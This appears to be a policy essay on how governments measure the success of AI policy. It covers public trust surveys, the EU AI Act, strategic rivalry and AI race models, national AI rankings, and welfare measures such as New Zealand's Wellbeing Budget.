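The evidence that people must trust AI before they use it is mixed. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trust AI use it more often, with a correlation of 0.48. But the same team had also surveyed 17 of the same countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next two years, the share of employees who reported that their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Trust is therefore probably not a strict precondition for use. It may still matter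 for higher-stakes uses, and adoption might have grown faster with more of it.

### What the 47-country survey measured

Canada's trust figures come from the same study by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with funding from the consultancy KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed an online survey, with at least 1,001 in each country. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring and promotion.

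They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. To measure it, they asked how willing people were to rely on a system's output and to share information with it. They asked separately whether people considered AI systems trustworthy and whether they accepted their use.

| Share of people who | All 47 countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
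|---|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Consider AI systems trustworthy | 58% | 52% | 69% |
| Accept the use of AI at least moderately | 72% | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| Consider current safeguards adequate | 43% | 37% | 55% |

The headline figure of 46% includes people who were only "somewhat willing" to trust AI. Another 19% were neither willing nor unwilling, and 35% were unwilling. Gillespie and colleagues call the last two groups wary, but a government could equally report that only about a third of people are unwilling to trust AI.

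Trust also depends on what the AI does. It was highest for healthcare, at 52%, and lowest for hiring and promotion, at 42%. People trusted the technical ability of AI systems (65%) more than their safety and ethics (52%). These distinctions are sensible, but a single national trust score doesn't show them.

Trust in AI differs greatly between countries. In Nigeria 79% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 34% in Canada, 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland. Part of the gap may come from who answers online surveys. University-educated people trust AI more, and 87% of the Indian sample had a university degree. The Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were also more urban than their populations. Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern across countries after adjusting for age and education, but adjustment can't fully make up for having so few rural and less-educated people in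 the samples.

Polls may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, the philosopher doubts that low levels of trust recorded in polls show that people are actively refusing to trust, let alone that trustworthiness has fallen. Finland fits that doubt fairly well, since 55% of Finns regularly use AI but only 25% are willing to trust it.

Several surveys from 2026 provide more recent evidence, though they ask different questions. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness about AI, often in the same people. Attitudes have changed little since 2023. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), a Gallup report covering 37 countries, finds that optimism outweighs concern, though worry is high in Western countries.

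The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers governments' own use of AI and draws on a 2025 survey. Of the people surveyed, 43% were confident that AI would help agencies tailor services to individual needs, and 42% that it would cut costs. Only 35% expected fair treatment, and 32% expected agencies to protect personal information. About a third were not confident of any of the six good outcomes the survey listed.

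### Do high scores follow better safeguards?

People who trust AI tend to believe that their country regulates it well. Across individuals, Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between trust and the belief that current safeguards are adequate. The national averages they publish for the two measures are even more closely correlated, at about 0.91.

However, that is a correlation between two opinions, and 83% of people did not know of any AI law, regulation or policy in their own country. Most therefore can't be basing their opinion of the safeguards on knowledge of them.

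The EU offers a rough test of whether regulation raises trust, because its AI Act applies in all member states. Just over half of people in Spain were willing to trust AI, twice the share in Finland. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people in countries under the Act were no more likely than those in other advanced economies to consider regulation adequate. In Germany, the share who did fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, the year the Act entered into force. Passing a major AI law did not visibly raise confidence, but the survey took place before the Act's obligations began to apply, so it can't show whether enforcement will change people's minds.

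Trust in a government to regulate AI may reflect how people feel about institutions in general. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* reports that trust in each of these powers to regulate AI is tied to how favourably people see it overall. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 81% of Singaporeans and 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with a global average of 54%. The details of AI law alone would be unlikely to explain this gap.

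The OECD found a weaker version of this pattern. People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government are not necessarily more optimistic. In the 47-country survey, Norway had the highest trust in AI of any advanced economy, and most Norwegians had at least moderate confidence in their government's use of it. In the OECD's survey, Norway was one of the countries where more than 40% of people had low confidence in their government's use of AI. The surveys used different thresholds and question wording, so a minister could truthfully describe Norwegians as either trusting or sceptical.

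However, some evidence suggests that knowing about safeguards may raise trust. Norwegians are more aware of AI laws than people in any other advanced economy, at 32%, and awareness in China is higher still, at 49%. A more direct test would compare national trust scores with an outside assessment of each country's safeguards, such as the Global Index on Responsible AI, which Gillespie and colleagues used to help choose a varied set of countries.

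### The dispute over "trustworthy AI" in the EU

With its AI Act, the EU tries to make trustworthiness a legal requirement. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits those whose risks the EU considers unacceptable, for instance because they violate fundamental rights. Before providers put a high-risk system on the market, they must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

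Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the proposal mostly left it to developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. Developers of many high-risk systems could choose to check their own work instead of hiring an outside auditor. People affected by a system's decisions, such as benefits claimants, had no defined role.

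Laux and colleagues also object that a certificate divides systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones before anyone uses them. They think an institution has to maintain trustworthiness through continuing controls, communication and accountability. And they doubt that the law can produce trust by itself. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulator, the AI Act must first earn trust of its own. But people may instead trust the regulator because they already like the technology, in which case trust depends on how AI affects them in practice. Research on risk supports both explanations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), Laux and colleagues want regulators to involve the public more.

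*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* defends the law's approach as a division of labour. Providers manage the risks and regulators oversee the certification. A patient can't inspect a diagnostic system, so they need stand-ins for trustworthiness, such as a certificate or the CE marking that high-risk systems must carry. This approach is practical because an inspector can check whether a provider assessed a system's risks, but not whether citizens ought to trust it.

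*Beyond trustworthy AI* instead criticises the Act for promoting trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust. That omission is partly a strength on O'Neill's argument, because a law can require providers to deserve trust but can't require citizens to give it. The objection about who decides still stands, because a regulator can confirm that a developer followed the procedure while leaving the developer's judgement of what is acceptable in place. The CE marking is useful evidence about a system, but it certifies less than trustworthiness.

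### Publicity and safeguards

A government can try to raise trust by promoting AI or by making it safer. Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest factor was the belief that current safeguards are adequate, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. People one standard deviation higher on this factor scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, other things being equal. The corresponding figures were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks.

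The model includes people's beliefs about safeguards, not the safeguards themselves, so it is not clear evidence for choosing safeguards over publicity. An advertising campaign about how well the state regulates AI might strengthen the same beliefs. The model also shows only associations, so people may think well of the rules because they already trust AI.

The effects on citizens are easier to compare in Country B, where the government could either persuade everyone to trust every service or fix 20 of the unreliable services that citizens distrust.

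| Policy in Country B | Trust score | Reliable services trusted | Unreliable services trusted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 55 of 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Publicity for all services | 100% | 60 of 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Safeguards that nobody hears about | 60% | 55 of 80 | 5 | 30 |
| Safeguards, with accurate news of which services improved | 80% | 75 of 80 | 5 | 10 |

Publicity gives the highest trust score, but it leads citizens to rely on 35 more unreliable services. Safeguards alone leave the score unchanged and add mistakes, because citizens keep refusing services that have become reliable. Nobody is worse off than before, but nobody benefits until people learn that the services have improved. The best result needs both safeguards and information that lets people tell reliable services from unreliable ones. In Country A, the same safeguards would halve the mistakes, and the trust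 score would stay at 100%.

Audits are one way to provide such information. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, points out that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other person decides whether to give it. A good audit can show whether someone is trustworthy, which gives people a reason to trust them or not. Misplaced trust mainly benefits people who want to deceive. Even a good audit leaves some doubt, and a University of Cambridge lecture observes that people need trust precisely because all guarantees are incomplete.

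In the 47-country survey, 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that came with such assurances. The most popular was a right to opt out of the system using their data, at 86%, and the least popular was approval by an independent third party, at 74%. People often overstate how much a safeguard would change their behaviour. Two thirds of employees who use AI at work reported relying on its output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Less trust might well be an improvement for these employees.

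Gillespie and colleagues suspect that trust fell between 2022 and 2024 partly because people who used AI more learned its limitations. A government with a target for trust would have had to record that as a failure. It could instead measure whether trust is well placed by having inspectors test a sample of AI services, then asking each service's users whether they rely on it. The survey costs little more than an ordinary opinion poll, but the testing is expensive. In the EU, the conformity assessments for high-risk systems could cover part of the testing if regulators published the results for each system.

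## Strategic advantage as a measure of success

One country can have a strategic advantage only if another is behind. By contrast, every country's GDP can rise at the same time, and citizens everywhere could become better at judging which AI systems to trust. A government that measures success by strategic advantage can't tell whether its policy worked until it knows how its rivals did. It may even prefer a choice that leaves its own citizens worse off.

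Suppose that state A has to choose between two options:

| | A's gain | B's gain | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Both states do better under option 1, so A's government picks it if it wants the most for its own citizens. If it wants the largest lead over B, it picks option 2, which leaves A worse off by 3 and B worse off by 6.

Most governments probably fall between these extremes. We can describe them with the score

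(A's gain) − *k* × (B's gain)

where *k* is the weight on the rival's gain. At *k* = 0 the government ignores B, and at *k* = 1 it cares only about its lead. Option 1 scores 5 − 5*k* and option 2 scores 2 + *k*, so they tie at *k* = 0.5. An observer who sees A pick option 2 can infer that *k* is at least 0.5.

A government can have a high *k* out of fear rather than hostility. Suppose that A's government cares only about its own citizens but expects B to spend part of its gains on weapons, so that every point B gains makes A 0.6 points less safe. Option 1 is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to A's citizens and option 2 is worth 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. Because hostility and fear can lead to the same decision, an observer can't tell from the decision alone which one motivated it.

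If both governments have *k* = 1, their scores always add up to zero, so no diplomatic agreement can raise both. If both have a lower *k*, an agreement that makes both states richer can also raise both scores.

### Dominance, parity and sovereignty

Governments that write about strategic advantage may want dominance, parity or sovereignty. A country has dominance when it is so far ahead that no rival can match it, so only one country can have it. A country has parity when no rival is far ahead of it. It has sovereignty when it can run the AI it needs without another country's permission, which in principle every country could do.

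Suppose country C uses 10 units of computing power and rents 8 of them from a foreign company, while country D uses 5 units and owns them all. C is ahead until the company's government orders the company to stop serving C, leaving C with 2 units.

The United States pursues dominance. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments from its researchers, begins by describing "a race to achieve global dominance". In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. This is a prediction as well as an aim, and it may be wrong. The EU has shaped privacy rules around the world without having the largest technology companies.

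Later American statements sound more worried. According to ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told Congress in July 2026 that dominance "cannot be taken for granted". A month later, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) made leadership in science and technology a national security objective in its own right and warned that potential adversaries were contesting it.

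Kratsios also reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI for scientific research. Republican lawmakers defended it as a way to stay ahead of China, but a government with no rivals might also pay for scientific discoveries, so the sum is weak evidence about *k*. Restrictions on chip exports are stronger evidence, since their main benefit is that rivals have fewer chips.

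In September 2026 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" and proclaimed an era of "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration presented an accord with AI companies the same day, and that the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. A report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) warns that Washington increasingly depends on these companies to assess and control powerful AI systems. American dominance in AI may therefore largely mean the dominance of a few American companies.

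China still aims, as it has since 2017, to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds China's policy consistent since then, though its focus has broadened from developing AI to spreading it through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets whatever the United States does, whereas becoming the primary centre also depends on how other countries perform. Chatham House adds that China's approach to AI is also about regime stability, public safety and control over data, so its leaders' idea of security apparently includes protection against threats at home.

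The EU has more than one strategic aim. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 commits the EU to becoming "a global leader" while protecting democratic values and cultural diversity. By June 2026 the emphasis was on sovereignty. The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) describes a proposal that would require suppliers to use EU-made software and hardware for critical public contracts. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said these contracts cover only a small part of public services. In November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, which sounds more like a goal of parity. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he considers Europe far behind in developing AI but still able to gain a lot from using it.

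CERRE advises the EU not to imitate the American or Chinese model and to work with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, because AI is worth more to them as an input to the economy than "as a geopolitical end in itself". Amazon and Microsoft supported the project. Both would probably lose business if Europe built its own cloud industry, though CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the report's contents.

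Only the United States and China seek to dominate the most advanced AI, according to Chatham House. Many other governments want protection from those two. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities to demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad, which worries allies as well as rivals. Adshead (July 2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the United States had shown it could use an AI "kill switch", while the EU and Britain responded with measures for sovereign technology.

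Few countries can afford full independence. South Korea aims for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government. Chatham House considers that unrealistic for Britain, whose government plans to combine public computing, private computing on British soil and capacity held by foreign partners. Avoiding one supplier can also mean relying on another. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN builds Arabic language models to reduce dependence on American and Chinese ones, but the country relies heavily on infrastructure from Chinese suppliers.

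### Shares, models and chips

Snabe's blueprint contains the EU's clearest numerical proposal, which is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% today to 15% by 2030. The target is one of ten initiatives in the blueprint, which the Commission will now review, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). A group that includes the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same share in September. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* that the global total will keep growing while Europe adds capacity.

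That growth makes a large difference. Suppose that Europe has 5 units of capacity today and the rest of the world has 95:

| Growth in the rest of the world by 2030 | Capacity Europe needs for 15% | Increase for Europe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 3.4 times |
| 3 times | 50 | 10 times |
| 10 times | 168 | 34 times |

If the rest of the world triples its computing capacity, Europe could increase its own eightfold and still have only 12% of global capacity, short of its 15% target. It could also reach 15% without installing any chips if a financial crash closed enough data centres elsewhere. The share doesn't show whether European hospitals and factories have the computing power they need.

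Counting computing capacity by location also leaves out who controls it. A data centre in Frankfurt adds to Europe's share even when an American company runs it and the CLOUD Act applies to its data. Counting by ownership would measure sovereignty better, but it would leave out capacity that European firms use every day.

Another proxy is the number of leading models a country produces. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. By February 2025, however, the United States was only narrowly ahead in a ranking based on users' votes, which the index also reported. The top American model's lead over the top Chinese one had fallen to 1.7%, from 9.3% in January 2024.

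A count of models depends on who decides which ones are notable, and it gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation. A gap in test scores depends on the test. If one model answers 98% of questions correctly and another 96%, they are two points apart, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes. The gap also shrinks as a test becomes too easy for both. Measuring the gap in months avoids some of these problems, but companies can keep their best models unreleased. A gap between models also doesn't measure how widely people use them. A country that is six months behind but puts AI into its factories faster might gain more from it, and spreading AI is now a priority for the Chinese government.

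Chip self-sufficiency is the share of a country's chips that it makes itself. A sanctioned government could report a rise in this share as progress even if the country has fewer chips and makes no more than before. For example, suppose a country uses 100 AI chips, of which it makes 30. If a foreign export ban cuts its imports from 70 to 20, its self-sufficiency doubles from 30% to 60%, with 30 of its 50 chips made at home.

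The measure also leaves out the machines that make the chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Aghion and Vestager's group wants Europe to exploit such chokepoints. A country that imports most of its chips may still be fairly secure if its suppliers need something from it in return.

### A model of an AI race

Some researchers worry that governments and companies concerned with their position will cut back on safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

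The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 after any disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore plays much the same role as *k*.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut brings a gain of *ε* × *s* × *e* / *μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

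*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or when *s* is 1, if the formula gives more than that. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than haste.

The result is different when every team knows everyone's capability. The leading team then needs just enough safety cuts to stay ahead of the second, so it takes large risks when the two are close. Setting *μ* to 1 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

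| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have different levels of enmity and uncertain information. The race in the model also happens only once, so teams can't make promises or punish rivals for breaking them. Safety always slows a team down in the model, but real customers and armies may prefer a system that works reliably.

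Two further assumptions make the race more dangerous. One is that the first AI decides the whole outcome, whereas countries that came second with most earlier technologies still did well from them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes the other, that a disaster hurts every team equally. If a disaster spared the losers, each team would have less reason to hurry, because losing would be safer.

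*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model. When the winner gains a large advantage, the players race however large the possible catastrophe, because each fears coming second. Economists usually expect a large possible loss to make people wait instead, since waiting lets them avoid a mistake they can't undo.

### The cost of falling behind

The usual reply to race models is that slowing down is also dangerous. The White House's August strategy warns that military uses of advanced technology leave less time for decisions and extend the reach of armed forces. A state that lags far behind may be unable to defend itself, or may have to accept a rival's demands without a fight.

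The race model supports this reply better than its pessimistic results might suggest. Two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose *s* = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If only one of them switches to complete safety, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5% and its expected payoff halves from 0.25 to 0.125. The risk of disaster falls only to 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins.

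If both teams switch to complete safety, there is no disaster and each team's expected payoff doubles to 0.5. Either could then gain a little by cheating. A cheater does best by lowering its safety to about 0.82, which raises its payoff to 0.54 and lowers the honest team's to 0.33. In this example, both teams therefore gain a lot from an agreement and have little temptation to break it, but each would want to check that the other was keeping to it.

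*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper disputes this description, arguing that racing may bring fewer benefits than its supporters expect, raises the risk of catastrophe, and makes the rival more likely to race too. If the last point is right, a government can't treat its rival's choice as fixed, and restraint becomes more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

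Supporters and opponents of racing mostly disagree about how great the dangers of an accident and a rival's victory are, and about whether governments could verify an agreement. American policy doesn't settle the disagreement, since Washington opened a dialogue with China about AI while continuing to seek primacy, according to IANS. A government that cared only about its lead would gain little from such talks, unless it wanted to slow its rival down or learn about it.

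### Are social aims a cover?

In March 2024 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, published a collection of essays on AI industrial policy in several countries. Its editors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, concluded that governments use this policy to increase geopolitical leverage and economic competitiveness but "cloak" those objectives under thinly defined aims of "AI for social good". They ask why a state should pay for educational software instead of more school lunches, or for medical AI instead of home care. A government that mainly wanted healthier citizens would have to compare these options, but AI strategies seldom include such comparisons.

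The claim is consistent with the surveillance purchases that followed unrest in China, since the contracts local governments signed to gain control also supported an industry. It is also consistent with the fact that many strategies use ethical language but make few firm commitments to back it up.

But some governments are open about their strategic aims. The American plan's title refers to a race, and the AI Now Institute's own essay on European policy describes leaders who talk openly about competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Social aims can also be both sincere and useful to a state. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models serve speakers of local languages and reduce dependence on foreign companies, and a government could reasonably want both.

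Geopolitical competition can be a pretext for other goals. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) describes the plan as giving industry the green light to move as fast as it wants "all in the name of global competition". A company that dislikes regulation has an incentive to warn about China, whether or not the rule it opposes would slow its own country down.

We can test such claims by looking for decisions in which the two aims conflict. The EU's proposed rule on critical contracts is an example, because a hospital or ministry that can't buy the best foreign system may provide a worse service. If the Commission extended the rule to most public services despite this risk, it would clearly be giving sovereignty a large weight. With the rule limited to a few fields such as defence, we can infer much less.

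### National AI rankings

Governments can check their standing in the Global AI Index, in which the British media company Tortoise ranks 83 countries on indicators of implementation, innovation and investment. Chatham House reproduces the 2024 ranking, in which the United States came first, China second, Singapore third and Britain fourth. Tortoise considers a country's size as well as its total capacity, which helps explain why Singapore, with six million people, ranked above Germany and Japan.

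Stanford HAI has a similar ranking tool, with indicators for research, the economy, policy, infrastructure and other areas, and lets users change the weights. A country's position then depends partly on what the user cares about. The organisation that compiles a published index has usually already chosen the weights, and a minister who tries to raise the country's ranking adopts them as the country's own.

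Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are, and a country that improves every year can still fall in the ranking if others improve faster. The EU has no rank in Chatham House's table because Tortoise scores only individual countries, so the table doesn't show what EU members achieve together.

In the race model, disaster is more likely when teams know one another's capabilities than when nobody knows anything, so better rankings might encourage close rivals to take more risks. However, published rankings are probably too crude to have much of this effect, and governments also need information about one another to trust an agreement.

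Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments on how ready they are to use AI in public services. In editions up to 2024, its Government AI Readiness Index gave equal weight to three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government pillar was the average of four dimensions. One of them, vision, depended only on whether the country had a national AI strategy. A published strategy earned 100 points, one in preparation earned 50, and having none earned 0.

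A country with no strategy could add 8.3 points to its total score out of 100 by publishing one, because vision made up a quarter of one of the three pillars (100 ÷ 4 ÷ 3 = 8.3). Starting a draft was enough for half of those points. To gain as much from its technology sector, a country would have had to raise its score on that pillar by 25 points, which could take many years. A short strategy with no funding scored the same on the vision indicator as a detailed one with a budget.

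The 2025 edition has six pillars, so this arithmetic no longer applies, although a strategy still counts towards the policy capacity pillar. Oxford Insights has good reason to include strategies, since a government that has thought about AI is probably better prepared than one that has not. But including them gives governments an easy way to climb the ranking, as some did with the World Bank's Doing Business index. This incentive could be one reason so many countries now have a strategy, though nobody has separated its influence from that of other causes.

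## Social welfare as a measure of success

Growth, trust and strategic advantage matter mostly for their effects on people's lives. A social welfare function is meant to score those effects directly. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938, and economists have since proposed many versions, which differ in whose gains count most.

Suppose a country has five households with yearly incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 thousand euros, or 300 in total. Its government can afford one of three AI policies. Policy 1 supports a company that the richest household owns and adds 30 to that household's income. Policy 2 lowers the price of a service that everyone uses, which is worth 3 to each household. Policy 3 retrains the poorest household's earner, which raises their pay by 4.

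A government that wants the highest total income picks policy 1. Utilitarians instead add up utility, the benefit that each household gets from its income. An extra euro usually matters less to a rich household than to a poor one, so economists often use the natural logarithm of income, which builds in diminishing returns as it did in the budget model. Policy 1 adds ln(180/150) = 0.18. Policy 2 adds

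ln(23/20) + ln(33/30) + ln(43/40) + ln(63/60) + ln(153/150) = 0.38

so it is about twice as good by this measure, although it raises total income by half as much.

| Policy | Total income | Sum of log incomes | Poorest household's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 30 for the richest | +10% | +0.18 | 20 |
| 2: 3 for everyone | +5% | +0.38 | 23 |
| 3: 4 for the poorest | +1.3% | +0.18 | 24 |

Policy 3 is best if the government looks only at the worst-off household, a rule that economists took from the philosopher John Rawls. Many people find that too strict because it ignores the other four households. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the badly off but still count everyone else's. Utilitarians favour the poor for a different reason, which is that poor people benefit more from the same euro.

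A single number can express how strongly a government favours poorer households. In a formula that the economist Anthony Atkinson made popular, each household with income *y* contributes

*y*^(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η*)

to the score. At *η* = 0 this is just total income, and as *η* approaches 1 it ranks policies in the same way as the logarithm. A euro is worth 2^*η* times as much to a household with half the income. Policies 1 and 2 tie when *η* is about 0.52, so a government that picks policy 1 behaves as if a euro were worth at most 1.4 times as much to a household half as rich.

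That inference assumes the government can't redistribute. If it chose policy 1, taxed away 12 of the richest household's gain and gave 3 to each of the others, four households would have what policy 2 gives them and the richest would have 168 instead of 153. This is the standard argument for pursuing growth first, and it works only if the government actually makes the transfer.

Amartya Sen objected that income isn't what matters in itself. Suppose that two households have the same income, but one includes a wheelchair user who has to spend a large part of it on getting to work. An income measure would rate them equal, but they can't live equally well. Happiness isn't a safe replacement, because people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to expect little and be content with it. Sen proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy,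 moving around and taking part in public life. This is more convincing than measuring income but harder to calculate, since someone has to decide which capabilities to include and how much each one counts.

### Welfare in AI strategies

Governments often mention welfare in their AI strategies, though only 23 of 74 name human rights as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin cite Jamaica's 2024 strategy, which aims to give citizens the digital skills to share in the benefits of AI, and Zambia's, which emphasizes equitable benefits. The African Union's regional strategy makes solving societal problems a goal, and member states tend to follow it.

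Three countries have gone further by attaching money or an indicator to such aims. Part of India's US$1.14 billion mission funds AI tools in the country's many languages, which could help people whom English-language software doesn't serve. The whole mission costs less than US$1 per Indian. Canada's 2026 strategy includes about C$400 million for health, or roughly C$10 per Canadian. Mexico's indicator is the number of AI projects with a social purpose.

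None of these figures measures welfare. Mexico's indicator would be higher for ten projects that help nobody than for one that helps a million people. Canada has a budget for health but no health target, even though a Toronto hospital was able to count unexpected deaths before and after it introduced a warning system. A similar count at every hospital that receives the money would measure welfare, though narrowly.

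Governments rarely set welfare targets, for understandable reasons. Such targets require them to make value judgements. A target for total income, one for the poorest household and one for life expectancy would each favour different people, while almost nobody objects to more firms using AI. The effects can also take longer to appear than a minister's time in office. At a United Nations (2026) event in July, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme said that safety and happiness shift from day to day while climate and natural capital change over decades, and admitted that nobody has worked out how to make policy for both at once.

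A digital ministry also has little reason to promise welfare gains that it mostly doesn't control. If fewer patients die, for example, the health ministry, the hospitals and perhaps a warmer winter will all have contributed. Measuring welfare is difficult even for governments that want to do it. *Towards a wellbeing economy*, a study of wellbeing budgets in Australia and New Zealand, found that both governments struggled to choose measures, work out how the measures were connected and get reliable data.

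### New Zealand's Wellbeing Budget

New Zealand made one of the most serious attempts to govern by wellbeing. In 2019 its finance minister, Grant Robertson, presented a Wellbeing Budget that directed all new funding to five priorities. The Wellbeing Economy Alliance, an advocacy group, lists them in its *Case Studies* as building a low-emissions economy, supporting a thriving nation in the digital age, raising Māori and Pacific incomes and skills, reducing child poverty, and improving mental health. It estimates that they received roughly 5% of total spending. According to an account from the Milbank Memorial Fund, an American health foundation, ministers had to work together and fit their proposals to the new criteria, but the government allocated core spending on schools, hospitals and roads in the usual way.

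A 2020 law tried to make the approach permanent. It required the finance minister to state the government's wellbeing objectives before each budget and explain afterwards how they had guided its decisions. It also required the Treasury to report on the nation's wellbeing every four years. But the law let each government choose its objectives and did not require targets or weights.

This made it easy to comply without changing anything. The 2024 budget statement listed the new government's general policy goals and added that they "are also the Government's wellbeing objectives". The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) cites this as an example of how hard it had become to tell one set of priorities from another. It also quotes Derek Gill, whose review of the country's budgeting found no appreciable practical difference in the major decisions, apart from a few small programmes.

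The Treasury considered making the law stricter, for example by requiring governments to set objectives that voters could later hold them to. It expected a stricter law to give the public better information, but thought future governments would be more likely to repeal it. It recommended removing the requirements instead. The advice was not a neutral test of wellbeing budgeting, since the finance minister had asked for a bill about fiscal responsibility and the Treasury consulted only public bodies. Most respondents to a 2018 consultation had supported the wellbeing requirement.

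The New Zealand Parliament followed the advice. Its *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, in force since 1 July, repeals the wellbeing sections. Governments must still set long-term objectives for spending, revenue, the balance between them, debt and net worth. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, argues in the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) that a strong economy and better public services advance wellbeing anyway. She may be right, but her claim is harder to check without separate reporting on wellbeing.

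A separate law from 2018 did set welfare targets. One was to cut material hardship among children, meaning that their households go without several basic necessities, to 6% by 2028. The New Zealand Government's *Progress in the last financial year* gives these results:

| Share of children who live | 2017/18 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In material hardship | 13.3% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| On a low income, after housing costs | 22.8% | 18.2% | 17.8% |
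| On a low income, before housing costs | 16.5% | 12.7% | 12.6% |

Income poverty fell considerably, but hardship did not. Hardship dropped to 10.6% in 2022 but then rose again, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *Child material hardship rates climb to 10-year high*, so the 2028 target now looks out of reach. RNZ (2026), the public broadcaster, reports that the latest rate is significantly higher than in 2022 but not significantly different from 2018. Sen's objection fits these figures, because a government that looked only at incomes would see clear progress while about as many children as before went without basic things.

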